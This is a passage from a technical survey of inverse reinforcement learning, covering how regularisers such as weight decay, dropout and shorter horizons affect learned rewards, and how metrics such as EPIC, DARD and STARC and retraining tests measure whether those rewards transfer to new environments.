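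Dropout also penalizes rare features less, because examples in which a feature is zero add nothing to that feature's penalty. Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 75 training examples, 50 useful features that were each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless features that were always active. On test examples where a useful feature was active, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. Over all test examples, it was 55% and 53%. In a reward function, a rare feature might be contact with an obstacle. A large weight on this feature helps if the expert cares about contact, but hurts if contact only happened to coincide with one of the expert's choices.

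The derivation doesn't cover dropout on the hidden units of a deep network. The last layer of an adversarial discriminator is a logistic regression on those units. The formula therefore describes that layer while the units stay fixed, but training changes them too.

### Equivalent rewards with different penalties

Potential shaping changes the size of a reward's values, so any penalty on size will favour some shaped versions over others. In the hallway, suppose the learner stores separate numbers for going left, going right, being in A and being in B. The smallest numbers that make the right-hand path worth 1 more than the left-hand path are −¼ each for going left and being in A, and +¼ each for going right and being in B. The true reward had only one non-zero entry, but the penalised version has four, including a negative reward for being in A that the true reward lacks.

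The spreading gets worse over longer distances. If the hallway leads to a one-way corridor of ten cells, with a true reward of 1 in the last cell, the squared reward values sum to 1. A reward of 0.1 in each of the ten cells makes the corridor equally attractive, but its squared values sum to only 0.1. An L2 penalty on the values therefore favours spreading the reward along the corridor over placing it all at the end. In the original building, the spread-out reward may even be easier to learn from, since the agent gets feedback at every step. But if somebody then opens a side door straight into the last cell, this shortcut earns only 0.1 under the learned reward while the long way round earns 1, though both are really worth 1.

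An L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, is 1 for both versions. It is no longer neutral between them when the discount factor γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in the tenth cell is worth 0.39 on entering the corridor, so a reward of 0.39 in the first cell explains the same choice with a smaller L1 penalty. Both penalties then move the reward away from the goal and towards the place where the expert made the decision.

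Shrinking all rewards by the same factor has a different effect. Ho and Ermon point out that rescaling the allowed cost functions amounts to changing the strength of the entropy term, the *temperature* that sets how random the policy is. In the one-state world, the policy takes the first action with probability σ(d/α) at temperature α. The penalised gap of 1.18 gives 76% at a temperature of 1 and 91% at a temperature of 0.5, so lowering the temperature undoes the shrinkage. An agent trained with no entropy term takes the first action whenever the gap is positive, whether it is 1.18 or infinite.

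A regulariser can therefore make held-out demonstrations much more likely by reducing overconfidence, without changing the best policy for the frozen reward. It changes that policy only if it shrinks some parts of the reward more than others, as in the six-demonstration example, where b − a depended on one demonstration and shrank more than a + b. The difference in scale can also make it misleading to compare rewards with and without weight decay at one fixed temperature, because an agent trained on a smaller reward acts more randomly even if the rewards are otherwise identical. The change of scale can be large in deep networks. For example, in a three-layer network with no bias terms and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, making every weight 10% smaller makes the output 27% smaller.

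### Penalties on weights, on reward values and on the policy

"Regularised" has at least three meanings in the IRL literature. Weight decay shrinks the parameters of the reward function. When the learner stores one number per state-action pair, those parameters are the reward values. In a neural network, shrinking a weight changes the reward in many states at once, including states that neither the expert nor the policy has visited.

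Ho and Ermon's ψ acts on the reward's values. *RIZE* (2025) restates their objective in terms of rewards. The reward function maximises, and the policy minimises,

(expert's average reward) − (policy's average reward) − (policy's entropy) − ψ(R).

The ψ that leads to GAIL is an average over the expert's state-action pairs. If a pair has reward r, that pair's term in the average is r − log(1 − e^(−r)), which is 4.62 at r = 0.01, falls to a minimum of 1.39 at r = 0.69, and rises to 5.01 at r = 5. The reward at this minimum is the one GAIL's discriminator gives to every pair once training has succeeded.

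*IQ-Learn* (2021) also penalises reward values, although it has no reward network. It learns a Q-function, which estimates the return from taking an action in a state and then following the policy, with a bonus for entropy. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q leaves the immediate reward, so for a fixed policy each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward. IQ-Learn penalises this implied reward. Separately adding weight decay to the Q-network would shrink long-run values instead of immediate rewards.

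A squared penalty shows what such methods do to individual values. Let e and p be the frequencies with which the expert and the policy visit a state-action pair. If the penalty is c times the average squared reward over an equal mixture of expert and policy data, the best reward against a given policy is

R = (e − p) / (c(e + p)).

With c = 1, a pair that only the expert visits gets a reward of 1, a pair that only the policy visits gets −1, and a pair that the expert visits three times as often as the policy gets 0.5. The penalty bounds the reward, which an L2 penalty on network weights does only indirectly. *LS-IQ* (2023) shows that training with this kind of penalty minimises the χ² divergence (a measure of squared differences) between the expert's distribution and the mixture. It also lists problems that IQ-Learn still has despite its penalty, including Q-functions of arbitrary scale and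 exploding training targets.

If neither the expert nor the policy visits a pair, e and p are both zero and the formula does not determine the reward. Penalties that average over data don't constrain the reward there either, so it depends on how the network extrapolates. This matters little for imitation but may matter a great deal in a retraining test.

A third group of methods regularises the policy. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent a bonus for randomness and looks for rewards under which the expert's policy is the best one, bonus included. Maximum-entropy IRL is the special case in which the bonus is the Shannon entropy, and one solution is then the reward log π(a | s), where π is the expert's policy. The paper also allows other bonuses, such as the Tsallis entropy, one version of which is the sum of p(1 − p) over the actions'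 probabilities p.

This choice affects the reward that a learner infers from an expert who never errs. With Shannon entropy, an action that the expert never takes gets a reward of minus infinity. With that version of the Tsallis entropy, an expert who always takes the first of two actions gets rewards of 0 and −2. A gap of 2 already makes the expert's behaviour optimal, so the unbounded gap from the start of this section doesn't occur. But this fix changes the assumption about how experts make mistakes and doesn't constrain the reward network. The ambiguity from shaping also remains, since Jeon and colleagues prove that a shaped reward leads to the same optimal policy under any of these bonuses.

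### A shorter horizon as a regulariser

One can also restrict how far ahead the learner looks by lowering the discount factor. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) argue that setting it below the expert's true value reduces overfitting when demonstrations are scarce. They also argue that the learner should choose the reward and the discount factor together.

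Their main theorem bounds the loss, which is the largest shortfall in true value, over all states, of a policy that is optimal for the learned pair. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor and γ the one used in learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with rewards between 0 and M,

loss ≤ 2M/(1 − γ)² × √(log(SK/2δ) / 2N) + M(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

N is the number of demonstrated state-action pairs, S is the number of states, and K is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount factor γ. The square-root term is the estimation error, which rises with γ and falls as N grows. The other term is the error from short-sightedness, which falls as γ rises and reaches zero at γ = γ₀. The sum of the two may therefore be lowest at an intermediate γ.

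To see what the bound amounts to, take γ₀ = 0.9, M = 1, N = 100 and a logarithm of 10,000, and hold K fixed:

| Discount factor used in learning | Estimation error | Short-sightedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.9 | 42.9 | 0 | 42.9 |

With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a bound of 42.9 rules nothing out and a bound of 9.7 rules out very little. The lowest bound is 9.42, at a discount factor of about 0.14. With 1,000 pairs, the bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0.73, and with 10,000 pairs, it is lowest at the true discount factor. The theorem explains why scarce data might favour a shorter horizon, but it doesn't establish how much shorter the horizon should be or how much would be gained.

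Even the direction of the effect rests partly on intuition. Xu and colleagues argue that the policy count K grows from 1 at a discount factor of 0 to nearly all policies as the factor approaches 1. But K starts at 1 only if the best immediate action in every state is fixed in advance. Otherwise, any deterministic policy can be made optimal, even for an agent that never looks ahead, by assigning a reward of 1 to the action the policy chooses in each state. The argument is more convincing for rewards that depend only on the state, as in their experiments, because a short-sighted agent then responds only to nearby rewards.

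The proof of the estimation part has a more serious weakness, because the error it measures is always zero. It measures error by the actions that the estimated expert takes and the real one doesn't, and there are none when the demonstrations come from a deterministic expert and contain no noise, as they do here. Zero error only means that the true reward is among those that fit the data. It doesn't limit how wrong the reward chosen from that set can be. The appendix also derives an error threshold that grows with the square root of N, while the threshold in the main text shrinks.

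The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Xu and colleagues used grids with nine actions and a 10% chance of a random move, in four tasks:

- a 10-by-10 grid with 4 goals
- a 15-by-15 grid with 6 goals
- a 10-by-10 grid with 10 coloured objects, where the reward is a linear function of nearby objects' features
- the same kind of grid with a non-linear reward

They adapted Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and maximum-entropy IRL, with a true horizon of 20 steps. To choose the horizon, they used 80% of the demonstrated pairs for training and 20% for validation. For the linear-programming method, they drew 20 random discount factors below the true one, learned a reward with each, and kept the factor whose policy disagreed with the expert in the fewest validation states. They repeated this in 10 random environments per task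 and scored each resulting policy by counting the states in the whole grid where its action differed from the expert's.

In all four tasks and for both algorithms, the best horizon was shorter than the true one at every amount of data. With few demonstrations, the number of errors usually fell as the horizon grew and then rose sharply. Choosing the horizon by cross-validation led to almost as few errors as an oracle that trained on all the demonstrations and could check every state, and clearly fewer than using the true horizon. This suggests that held-out demonstrations, despite their limits, are at least good enough to tune a regulariser for behaviour in the original environment.

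As the amount of data grew, the best discount factor started high, dropped sharply and then climbed slowly, whereas the bound predicts that it only rises for a fixed K. Xu and colleagues explain the high start by saying that looking ahead helps the learner generalize to unseen states near the demonstrated ones. That is plausible, but the bound doesn't include this benefit, because its estimation error always grows with the discount factor.

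Two details of the experiments make it hard to judge how much a shorter horizon helps. For maximum-entropy IRL, the experimenters generated new demonstrations for each horizon and kept the total number of states constant. A horizon of 5 therefore had four times as many trajectories as a horizon of 20, each from a new random start, and some of the improvement may come from that variety. They also removed the L1 penalty from Ng and Russell's method to isolate the effect of the horizon, so they never tested whether a shorter horizon works better than a penalty on the reward, or whether the two work better together.

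The policies also faced the same dynamics as the expert, so the scores measure generalisation to new states but not transfer to new dynamics. A short horizon could do harm when the dynamics change. In the original hallway, a learner with a discount factor of 0.5 and an L2 penalty would count the reward for being in room B at half, because it comes one step after the choice. The smallest weights that explain a gap of 1 are then 0.8 for turning right and 0.4 for being in B. After the swap, an agent that plans with the same discount factor values going right at 0.8 and going left at 0.2, so it walks into room A about 65% of the time. Without the short horizon, it would have been indifferent between the two directions.

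## How to measure whether a learned reward generalises

The simplest check on a learned reward is to hold back some demonstrations and compute their likelihood under that reward. This detects overconfidence and doesn't require knowing the true reward. For example, if an expert chooses the first of two actions 90% of the time, ten held-out choices might include the second action once. The average negative log-likelihood per choice is then 0.33 for the correct reward gap of 2.20, 0.39 for a penalised gap of 1.18, and 1.00 for a gap of 10, which an unregularised learner could reach after seeing only the first action.

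Held-out likelihood can't detect ambiguity in the reward. The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows why. It trains an ordinary classifier to predict the expert's actions, then works out the reward from the resulting policy and a constraint, such as a fixed reward for one "anchor" action in each state. Held-out choices can test the classifier but not the constraint. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectories, which held-out likelihood measures, separately from the error in the reward's parameters, which it doesn't measure.

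The likelihood of held-out demonstrations is a weak test of the reward in states that no expert visits, since a reward that is far too low in all of them can still score well. A reward that is wrongly high in one of these states should lower the likelihood, because the model then assigns more probability to trajectories that go there. But in a large environment the learner estimates the partition function from its policy's samples. If the policy hasn't reached that state, the estimate leaves it out, and the measured likelihood may not fall.

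### Scores from trained policies

Most studies evaluate a learned reward by measuring how well the policy trained alongside it performs under the true reward. In adversarial imitation, the reward changes throughout training, so this score depends on every reward the policy was trained on, as well as on the reinforcement learning algorithm. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) warn in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this practice may not reveal when a learned reward can't train a new policy from scratch, and they call for more evaluations based on retraining.

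*BiCQL-ML* (2025) uses a retraining test and averages the new policy's true return over 100 episodes. This measures something close to what a user of the reward cares about, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a correct reward fails the test if the algorithm can't optimise it. A wrong reward can also pass. If the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. A transfer test would detect this mistake only if the experimenter happened to choose an environment without A.

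The retraining score also depends on how easy the reward is to optimise. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which policies were trained to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6, the lowest of the six rewards tested. Policies trained on a shaped version of it scored 12.0, although both rewards have the same optimal policies, and policies trained on a reward learned from preferences scored 10.8. A regulariser that makes a reward smoother could likewise raise the retraining score without making the reward more accurate, so a policy trained on a shaped version of the true reward would be a useful control.

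*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists other choices that may affect the result, including the learning algorithm, the policy's architecture and the amount of computation. Too little training leaves a good reward poorly optimised, while too much gives the policy time to find the reward's errors. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) retrained policies on corrected rewards in three simulated tasks and got near-optimal results in all three. But in one of them, glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran for substantially more steps than the reward-learning phase had used. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as that phase. This is sensible when using such a reward, but a test at a single training length could hide the weakness, so a comparison of regularisers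 should report results at several lengths.

### Comparing rewards directly with EPIC

In a benchmark where the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it without training a policy. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because doubling every reward can make the difference large without changing any preferences, while a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but imply opposite preferences.

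Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are drawn independently from a distribution over states, and A is drawn from a distribution over actions. Shaping the reward with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R(s, a, s′). The average of −R(s, A, S′) then contains +Φ(s), and the average of γR(s′, A, S′) contains −γΦ(s′), so these terms cancel the added ones. The remaining constants also cancel.

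EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the correlation ρ is 1, 0.5 when ρ = 0.5, 0.71 when ρ = 0, and 1 when ρ = −1. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so it doesn't change the distance either. This is helpful for studying weight decay, which often shrinks the whole reward.

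EPIC can distinguish rewards that no demonstration in the two-room building can tell apart. With γ = 1, EPIC converts the true reward for being in room B, up to a constant, into 1 for arriving in B and 0 for every other step. It converts the reward for turning right into +½ for going right, −½ for going left and 0 for leaving a room. If the transitions come from an agent that acts at random in the original building, ρ is 0.82 and the distance is 0.30. If half of them come from the building with swapped doors, ρ is 0 and the distance is 0.71. The distance therefore depends on which transitions the experimenter includes.

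Gleave and colleagues prove that the return lost by following the learned reward's optimal policy is at most 16K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) times the EPIC distance, where R is the true reward. K is large if the optimal policies make transitions that the coverage distribution rarely includes. The bound also holds under new dynamics, but it is loose. If rewards are +1 or −1 and K is 1, its smallest possible value, the bound is below the largest possible loss only when the distance is below 0.125.

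Their experiments are more informative. In a simulated maze, they compared the true reward with rewards from four learning methods and with "Mirage", a reward they designed to fool the distances. They then trained policies on each reward in the original maze and in one with the wall moved:

| Reward | EPIC, random policy's transitions | EPIC, random and expert transitions | True return, original maze | True return, moved wall |
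|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, a small EPIC distance predicted a good return even after the wall was moved. The returns of AIRL's original policies in the first maze, about −5, didn't reveal that its rewards generalised poorly. But the learned rewards form only two groups, very good and very bad, and within the good group the distances don't rank the rewards in the same order as the returns after the move. The table is therefore weak evidence that EPIC could detect the modest improvement one might expect from a regulariser.

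The Mirage reward function equals the true reward except near one rarely visited state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An overfitted reward could easily have an error like this. The EPIC distance missed the error when the transitions came only from a random policy or only from an expert, but detected it when they came from both. Gleave and colleagues note that any method that treats the reward as a black box, including retraining, tests the reward only on the transitions it visits.

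### DARD and STARC

EPIC's standard form pairs states at random, so it may evaluate the reward on impossible transitions, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has no training data for such transitions, so its output on them may be meaningless. Weight decay or dropout could change these outputs, and therefore the EPIC distance, without affecting any policy. Wulfe and colleagues built a reward that was correct for every possible transition and random noise for impossible ones. In the bouncing-balls task, its EPIC distance from the true reward was about 0.64.

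Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment instead, and gave that reward a distance of 0. It also did better on learned rewards. In a task with a simulated robot arm, policies scored 82 when trained on a reward learned by regression and 33 on one learned from preferences. The preference reward was slightly closer than the regression reward to the true reward under EPIC (0.165 against 0.182), but slightly further away under DARD (0.064 against 0.050). Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is unreliable when all the actions available in a state earn nearly the same reward, which happens when the reward changes smoothly and time steps are short.

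DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same. In the two-room building, the distance between the reward for being in B and the reward for turning right is 0 with the original doors and 1 with the swapped ones. Both values are correct, so a small DARD distance in the training environment can't establish that a reward will transfer.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, made a further change. Suppose that an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for one state and 0 for the other is worth the same on average as 0.5 for both, so no policy's expected return changes if one replaces the other. EPIC and DARD can treat these rewards as different. STARC metrics remove such differences as well as shaping, for example by replacing R(s, a, s′) with

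E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is drawn from the dynamics and V is the value of some fixed policy under R. They then rescale each reward to a standard size and measure the distance between the results.

A STARC distance between two rewards is 0 exactly when they rank all policies in the same order in the given environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. EPIC has no such guarantee because its bound depends on the size of the reward's values, which can be large even when every policy earns nearly the same return. On 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC metric.

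The advantage is less clear in larger environments, where the distance has to be estimated from samples. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was 0.90, although the real distance is 0. The estimate for a random reward was 1.38, so the shaped copy was still correctly ranked as closer. To predict transfer, STARC also has to use the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be reused. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) extends this work to datasets that contain few of the possible transitions.

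### Ranking trajectories

Several recent papers use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced to compare a reward with a person's preferences. It takes pairs of trajectories and checks whether the reward prefers the same one as the person. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives it as

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

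where P counts the agreements, Q counts the disagreements, and X and Y count the pairs that only the reward or only the person rates as equal. With 8 agreements, 2 disagreements and no ties, the coefficient is 0.6. The preferences can also come from a true reward. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared learned rewards with true ones in this way, but on trajectories met during training, so the scores say little about new situations.

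*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) favours the coefficient over retraining, partly because training policies takes a lot of compute and partly because the coefficient is calculated from all the trajectories, not only the highest-ranked. Including all the trajectories is a drawback for detecting exploitable errors. Suppose a learned reward ranks 100 trajectories perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order and the coefficient is 0.96, yet maximising this reward would push a policy towards the worst trajectory.

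All these comparisons need a true reward or a person's judgements, but researchers can inspect a learned reward without either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used saliency maps, which show which parts of an input affect the output, and tests on altered inputs to find rewards that relied on surprising features. According to the paper, some of these faults may not stop a policy from succeeding.

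### Choosing a regulariser's strength without a true reward

Using weight decay means choosing its strength, λ, and in real use there is no true reward to guide the choice. Research papers often use a true reward anyway. *Learning Energy Networks with Generalized Fenchel-Young Losses* (2022) chose the strength of an L2 penalty for imitation by final performance, and *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation* (2024) tuned each algorithm for the highest average reward it reached at any of ten evaluations.

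Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, tested what happens without this help. They trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated control tasks, using behavioural cloning, adversarial imitation and a third method called PWIL. For each algorithm and task, they tried 100 random settings with each of five random seeds. They then repeatedly drew 25 of the settings, chose one using a substitute for the true reward, and checked the true return of the resulting policy. The substitutes included:

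- the difference between the agent's actions and the expert's in demonstrated states
- the Wasserstein distance between the states the agent visited and those in the demonstrations, which measures how far one set would have to move to match the other
- the return under the learned reward itself

The distance between visited states worked best for all three algorithms. When Hussenot and colleagues used it to choose the algorithm as well as its settings, the agents performed about as well as the expert. The learned reward was a poor guide, probably because in adversarial imitation it keeps changing and its scale differs between runs. Using held-out demonstrations instead of training demonstrations made little difference, so the researchers suggest that training on all the demonstrations may be better.

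Reusing settings from another task was less reliable. Adversarial imitation scored 0.12 on the simulated ant with settings chosen on a hopping robot, and 1.03 with settings chosen on the ant, where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the expert's. These settings included much more than the regulariser, so the result doesn't show that λ in particular transfers badly.

Hussenot and colleagues scored policies from the original training runs, so their method selects a λ that is good for imitation, and the best λ for a frozen reward could be different. An alternative is to train a new policy on each frozen reward and compare the states it visits with those in the demonstrations. This also wouldn't require the true reward, but it would require an extra training run per setting and would test the reward only in the original environment.

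### Tuning on the test environment

Picking the best-scoring setting can also bias a transfer test. Suppose a researcher tries 20 values of the weight decay coefficient λ, none of which has any effect, and measured returns average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 20 will score about 119 on average. If the unregularised baseline gets a single run, weight decay will appear to add about 19 points. Rerunning the chosen setting with new random seeds would remove this error, as would giving the baseline the same number of attempts.

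Repeating an experiment with new seeds doesn't help if its settings were chosen using information that a real user wouldn't have. In the two-room building, the scaling of the features decides which room weight decay leads to after the swap. A researcher who tried several scalings in the swapped building and kept the best one would report a successful transfer, and it would succeed again on every repetition. But the information about which room is better came from the true reward in the test environment, not from the demonstrations or the penalty. To avoid this, a study can choose λ in the original environment, or in a separate group of changed environments, and use the final test environments only after fixing it. Hussenot and colleagues found a similar bias within single tasks. On four robot-hand tasks, all three algorithms did much better with settings chosen by the true return than with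 settings chosen by any substitute, so the usual practice of choosing by true return can greatly overstate how well they would work where no true reward is available.

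## Experiments in which learned rewards fail away from the demonstrations

When Fu and colleagues introduced AIRL in 2017, they also tested the learned rewards under changed dynamics. In small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions, a learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal under the new dynamics. A reward that depended on both state and action produced a policy only slightly better than random. In a maze whose wall had moved, policies trained on the state-only reward scored −8.8 on average over five runs, close to the −8.5 achieved with the true reward. Policies trained on the state-action reward scored −31.2 because it encouraged the old route, which the wall now blocked.

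Those failures came mainly from ambiguity, since making the reward depend only on the state fixed them without extra demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses learning from a single expert without this restriction, and guarantees transfer only to local changes in the dynamics.

The learned reward also had little capacity to overfit in the 2017 tests, because Fu and colleagues used a linear function for it in the maze and on the simulated ant. Even so, the good result may depend on the set-up, because AIRL's state-only reward transferred badly in a similar maze that Gleave and colleagues used.

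Szot and colleagues kept the dynamics fixed and changed only the starts and goals. A reward that explained the expert's behaviour from every start would pass their test, even if it were a shaped version of the true reward.

### New starts on the plane

In their simplest task, the point on the plane has five moves to reach the goal, and the four demonstrations start from the four corners. Every method learned a state-only reward with a small neural network (one hidden layer of 128 units). Szot and colleagues froze each reward and used it to train new policies for 5 million steps, either from the original starts or from starts that did not overlap with them. Besides AIRL and their own method, BC-IRL, they tested three others:

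- exact maximum-entropy IRL, which computes the partition function on a grid
- guided cost learning, which estimates the partition function from samples
- f-IRL, which matches the distribution of states that the expert visits

The scores are final distances from the goal, squared according to the formula in the paper:

| Method | Policy trained alongside the reward | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
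|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

On a map, AIRL's reward is high along the four demonstrated paths, which form an X, and uniformly low elsewhere, while BC-IRL's reward rises smoothly towards the goal from every direction. Szot and colleagues attribute AIRL's pattern to the maximum-entropy objective, which doesn't require the reward to increase towards the goal in places the expert never went.

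Szot and colleagues label the errors in the table as standard errors over three seeds, but the standard error of three distances can't be larger than their mean, and AIRL's error of 0.78 is larger than its mean of 0.53. If the errors are standard deviations between seeds, one AIRL run ended about 1.4 from the goal and the other two ended within 0.2 of it. One run of exact maximum-entropy IRL would similarly have ended about 1.1 away, with the other two almost exactly at the goal. The clearest example of overfitting in the table is therefore f-IRL, whose mean distance from the goal rose from 0.08 on the original starts to 1.04 on new ones, with a much smaller spread between seeds. Guided cost learning failed even on the original starts, although the policy trained alongside its reward had imitated the expert perfectly.

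### How BC-IRL trains a reward

BC-IRL judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and score the states it reaches with the current reward.
2. Update the policy with one step of reinforcement learning on those scores.
3. In the demonstrated states, compare the updated policy's actions with the expert's. The loss is the average squared difference.
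4. Use the chain rule to work out how a small change in each reward parameter would have changed the policy update, and therefore the loss. Adjust the reward parameters to lower the loss.

Step 3 uses the same loss as behavioural cloning, but only the reward learns from it. The policy still learns by reinforcement learning.

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line, where the expert moves by +1. The policy draws its move from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In one batch it tries +0.5 and −0.5, and the positions it reaches have learned rewards p and q. A basic policy-gradient step with a learning rate of 1 shifts the mean by the average of reward × (move − mean), which is (p − q)/4. The loss is the squared difference between the new mean and the expert's move, ((p − q)/4 − 1)². If p and q are both 0, the slope of the loss is −0.5 in p and +0.5 in q, so BC-IRL raises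 the reward at +0.5 and lowers it at −0.5. The expert visited neither position, but a higher reward at +0.5 would have pushed the policy towards the expert's move.

Maximum-entropy IRL would lower the reward at both positions equally, because the policy visited both and the expert visited neither. If each position had its own reward value, repeated updates like this would produce a peak at +1 with no slope leading to it.

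In their experiments, Szot and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for step 2. They updated the policy once per reward update, continuing from the existing policy because retraining from scratch would take too long. The method doesn't work with algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC), whose policy update uses an estimate of long-run value rather than the reward itself. The loss also depends only on behaviour under the original dynamics, so BC-IRL does not address the ambiguity that a change of dynamics exposes.

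### Weak guidance and wrong optima

A frozen reward can fail a retraining or transfer test in two ways. It may give *weak guidance*, where the policy with the highest learned return is good, but the reward is so flat elsewhere that the learner doesn't find this policy in the time available. Or it may have a *wrong optimum*, so that even a perfect learner would learn a bad policy. More training helps with weak guidance but not with a wrong optimum.

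AIRL's reward failed on the plane mostly because it gave agents too little guidance toward the goal. When Szot and colleagues trained policies on it for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policies ended 0.08 from the goal, as close as the policy trained alongside the reward. All four demonstrations end at the centre, so the X of high rewards includes the centre. The reward's highest point was 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.02 for BC-IRL's reward. An agent that starts between the arms of the X can find the goal, but it first has to search a region where the reward is flat.

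A regularisation penalty that smooths the reward could extend a slope from the demonstrated paths into the flat region, but it would not help in the same way if the reward's highest point were in the wrong place.

Exact maximum-entropy IRL doesn't have to approximate the partition function, yet it still did worse than BC-IRL, which suggests that the objective is part of the problem. But the gap may come from one bad run out of three, and it almost disappears in a harder version of the task. In that version, an obstacle blocks the path, every 50-step episode starts in one corner, and the learner gets 100 demonstrations. On new starts, the distance was 0.79 ± 0.65 with BC-IRL's reward and 0.83 ± 0.01 with exact maximum-entropy IRL's.

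BC-IRL's reward also did badly on the original starts in this version. The policy trained alongside it ended 0.08 from the goal, but new policies trained on it ended 0.62 ± 0.60 away. With AIRL's reward, the distance was 1.42 on both the original and the new starts, so its failure there had little to do with the change of starts. Szot and colleagues also tried a hand-written reward for each reduction in the agent's distance to the goal, and policies trained on it did better than those trained on BC-IRL's reward.

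### Reaching with a robot arm

The strongest evidence from Szot and colleagues comes from a simulated Fetch robot, which has to move the end of its seven-jointed arm to within 0.1 metres of a goal in 20 steps. All 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 0.2-metre sides. The tests drew goals from larger cubes, and new policies had a million steps to learn. The table gives success rates averaged over three seeds:

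| Test goals | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old AIRL policy, no retraining | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m cube | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 m cube | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.55 m cube | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.55 m cube, demonstrated region excluded | 0.78 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

New policies trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 94% of the time in the 0.40-metre cube, far more often than the copied policies, even though the demonstrated region is only an eighth of that cube. In the 0.55-metre cube, where the demonstrated region makes up less than 5% of the volume, they did no better than the copied policies. The difference between BC-IRL and AIRL there (0.76 ± 0.16 against 0.34 ± 0.01) is large compared with the variation between seeds.

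Adding demonstrations did not close the gap. In the 0.55-metre cube, AIRL's reward led to a success rate of 0.42 with 5 demonstrations and 0.38 with 100. (For the latter setting, the paper also gives the 0.34 cited above.) BC-IRL's rate was 0.69 with 5 and 0.76 with 100, a difference well within the error. In the 0.40-metre cube, AIRL's rate rose from 0.84 to 0.93.

In the largest cube, AIRL's reward has to extrapolate, and more demonstrations from the same small region would add almost no information about distant goals. Its failure there therefore differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the error shrinks as the sample grows. Estimation error may explain part of the loss in the 0.40-metre cube. The result in the largest cube depends on what rewards the network and the training objective produce outside the demonstrated region. Weight decay can change those rewards, but the argument that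 it matters most when data are scarce doesn't apply directly.

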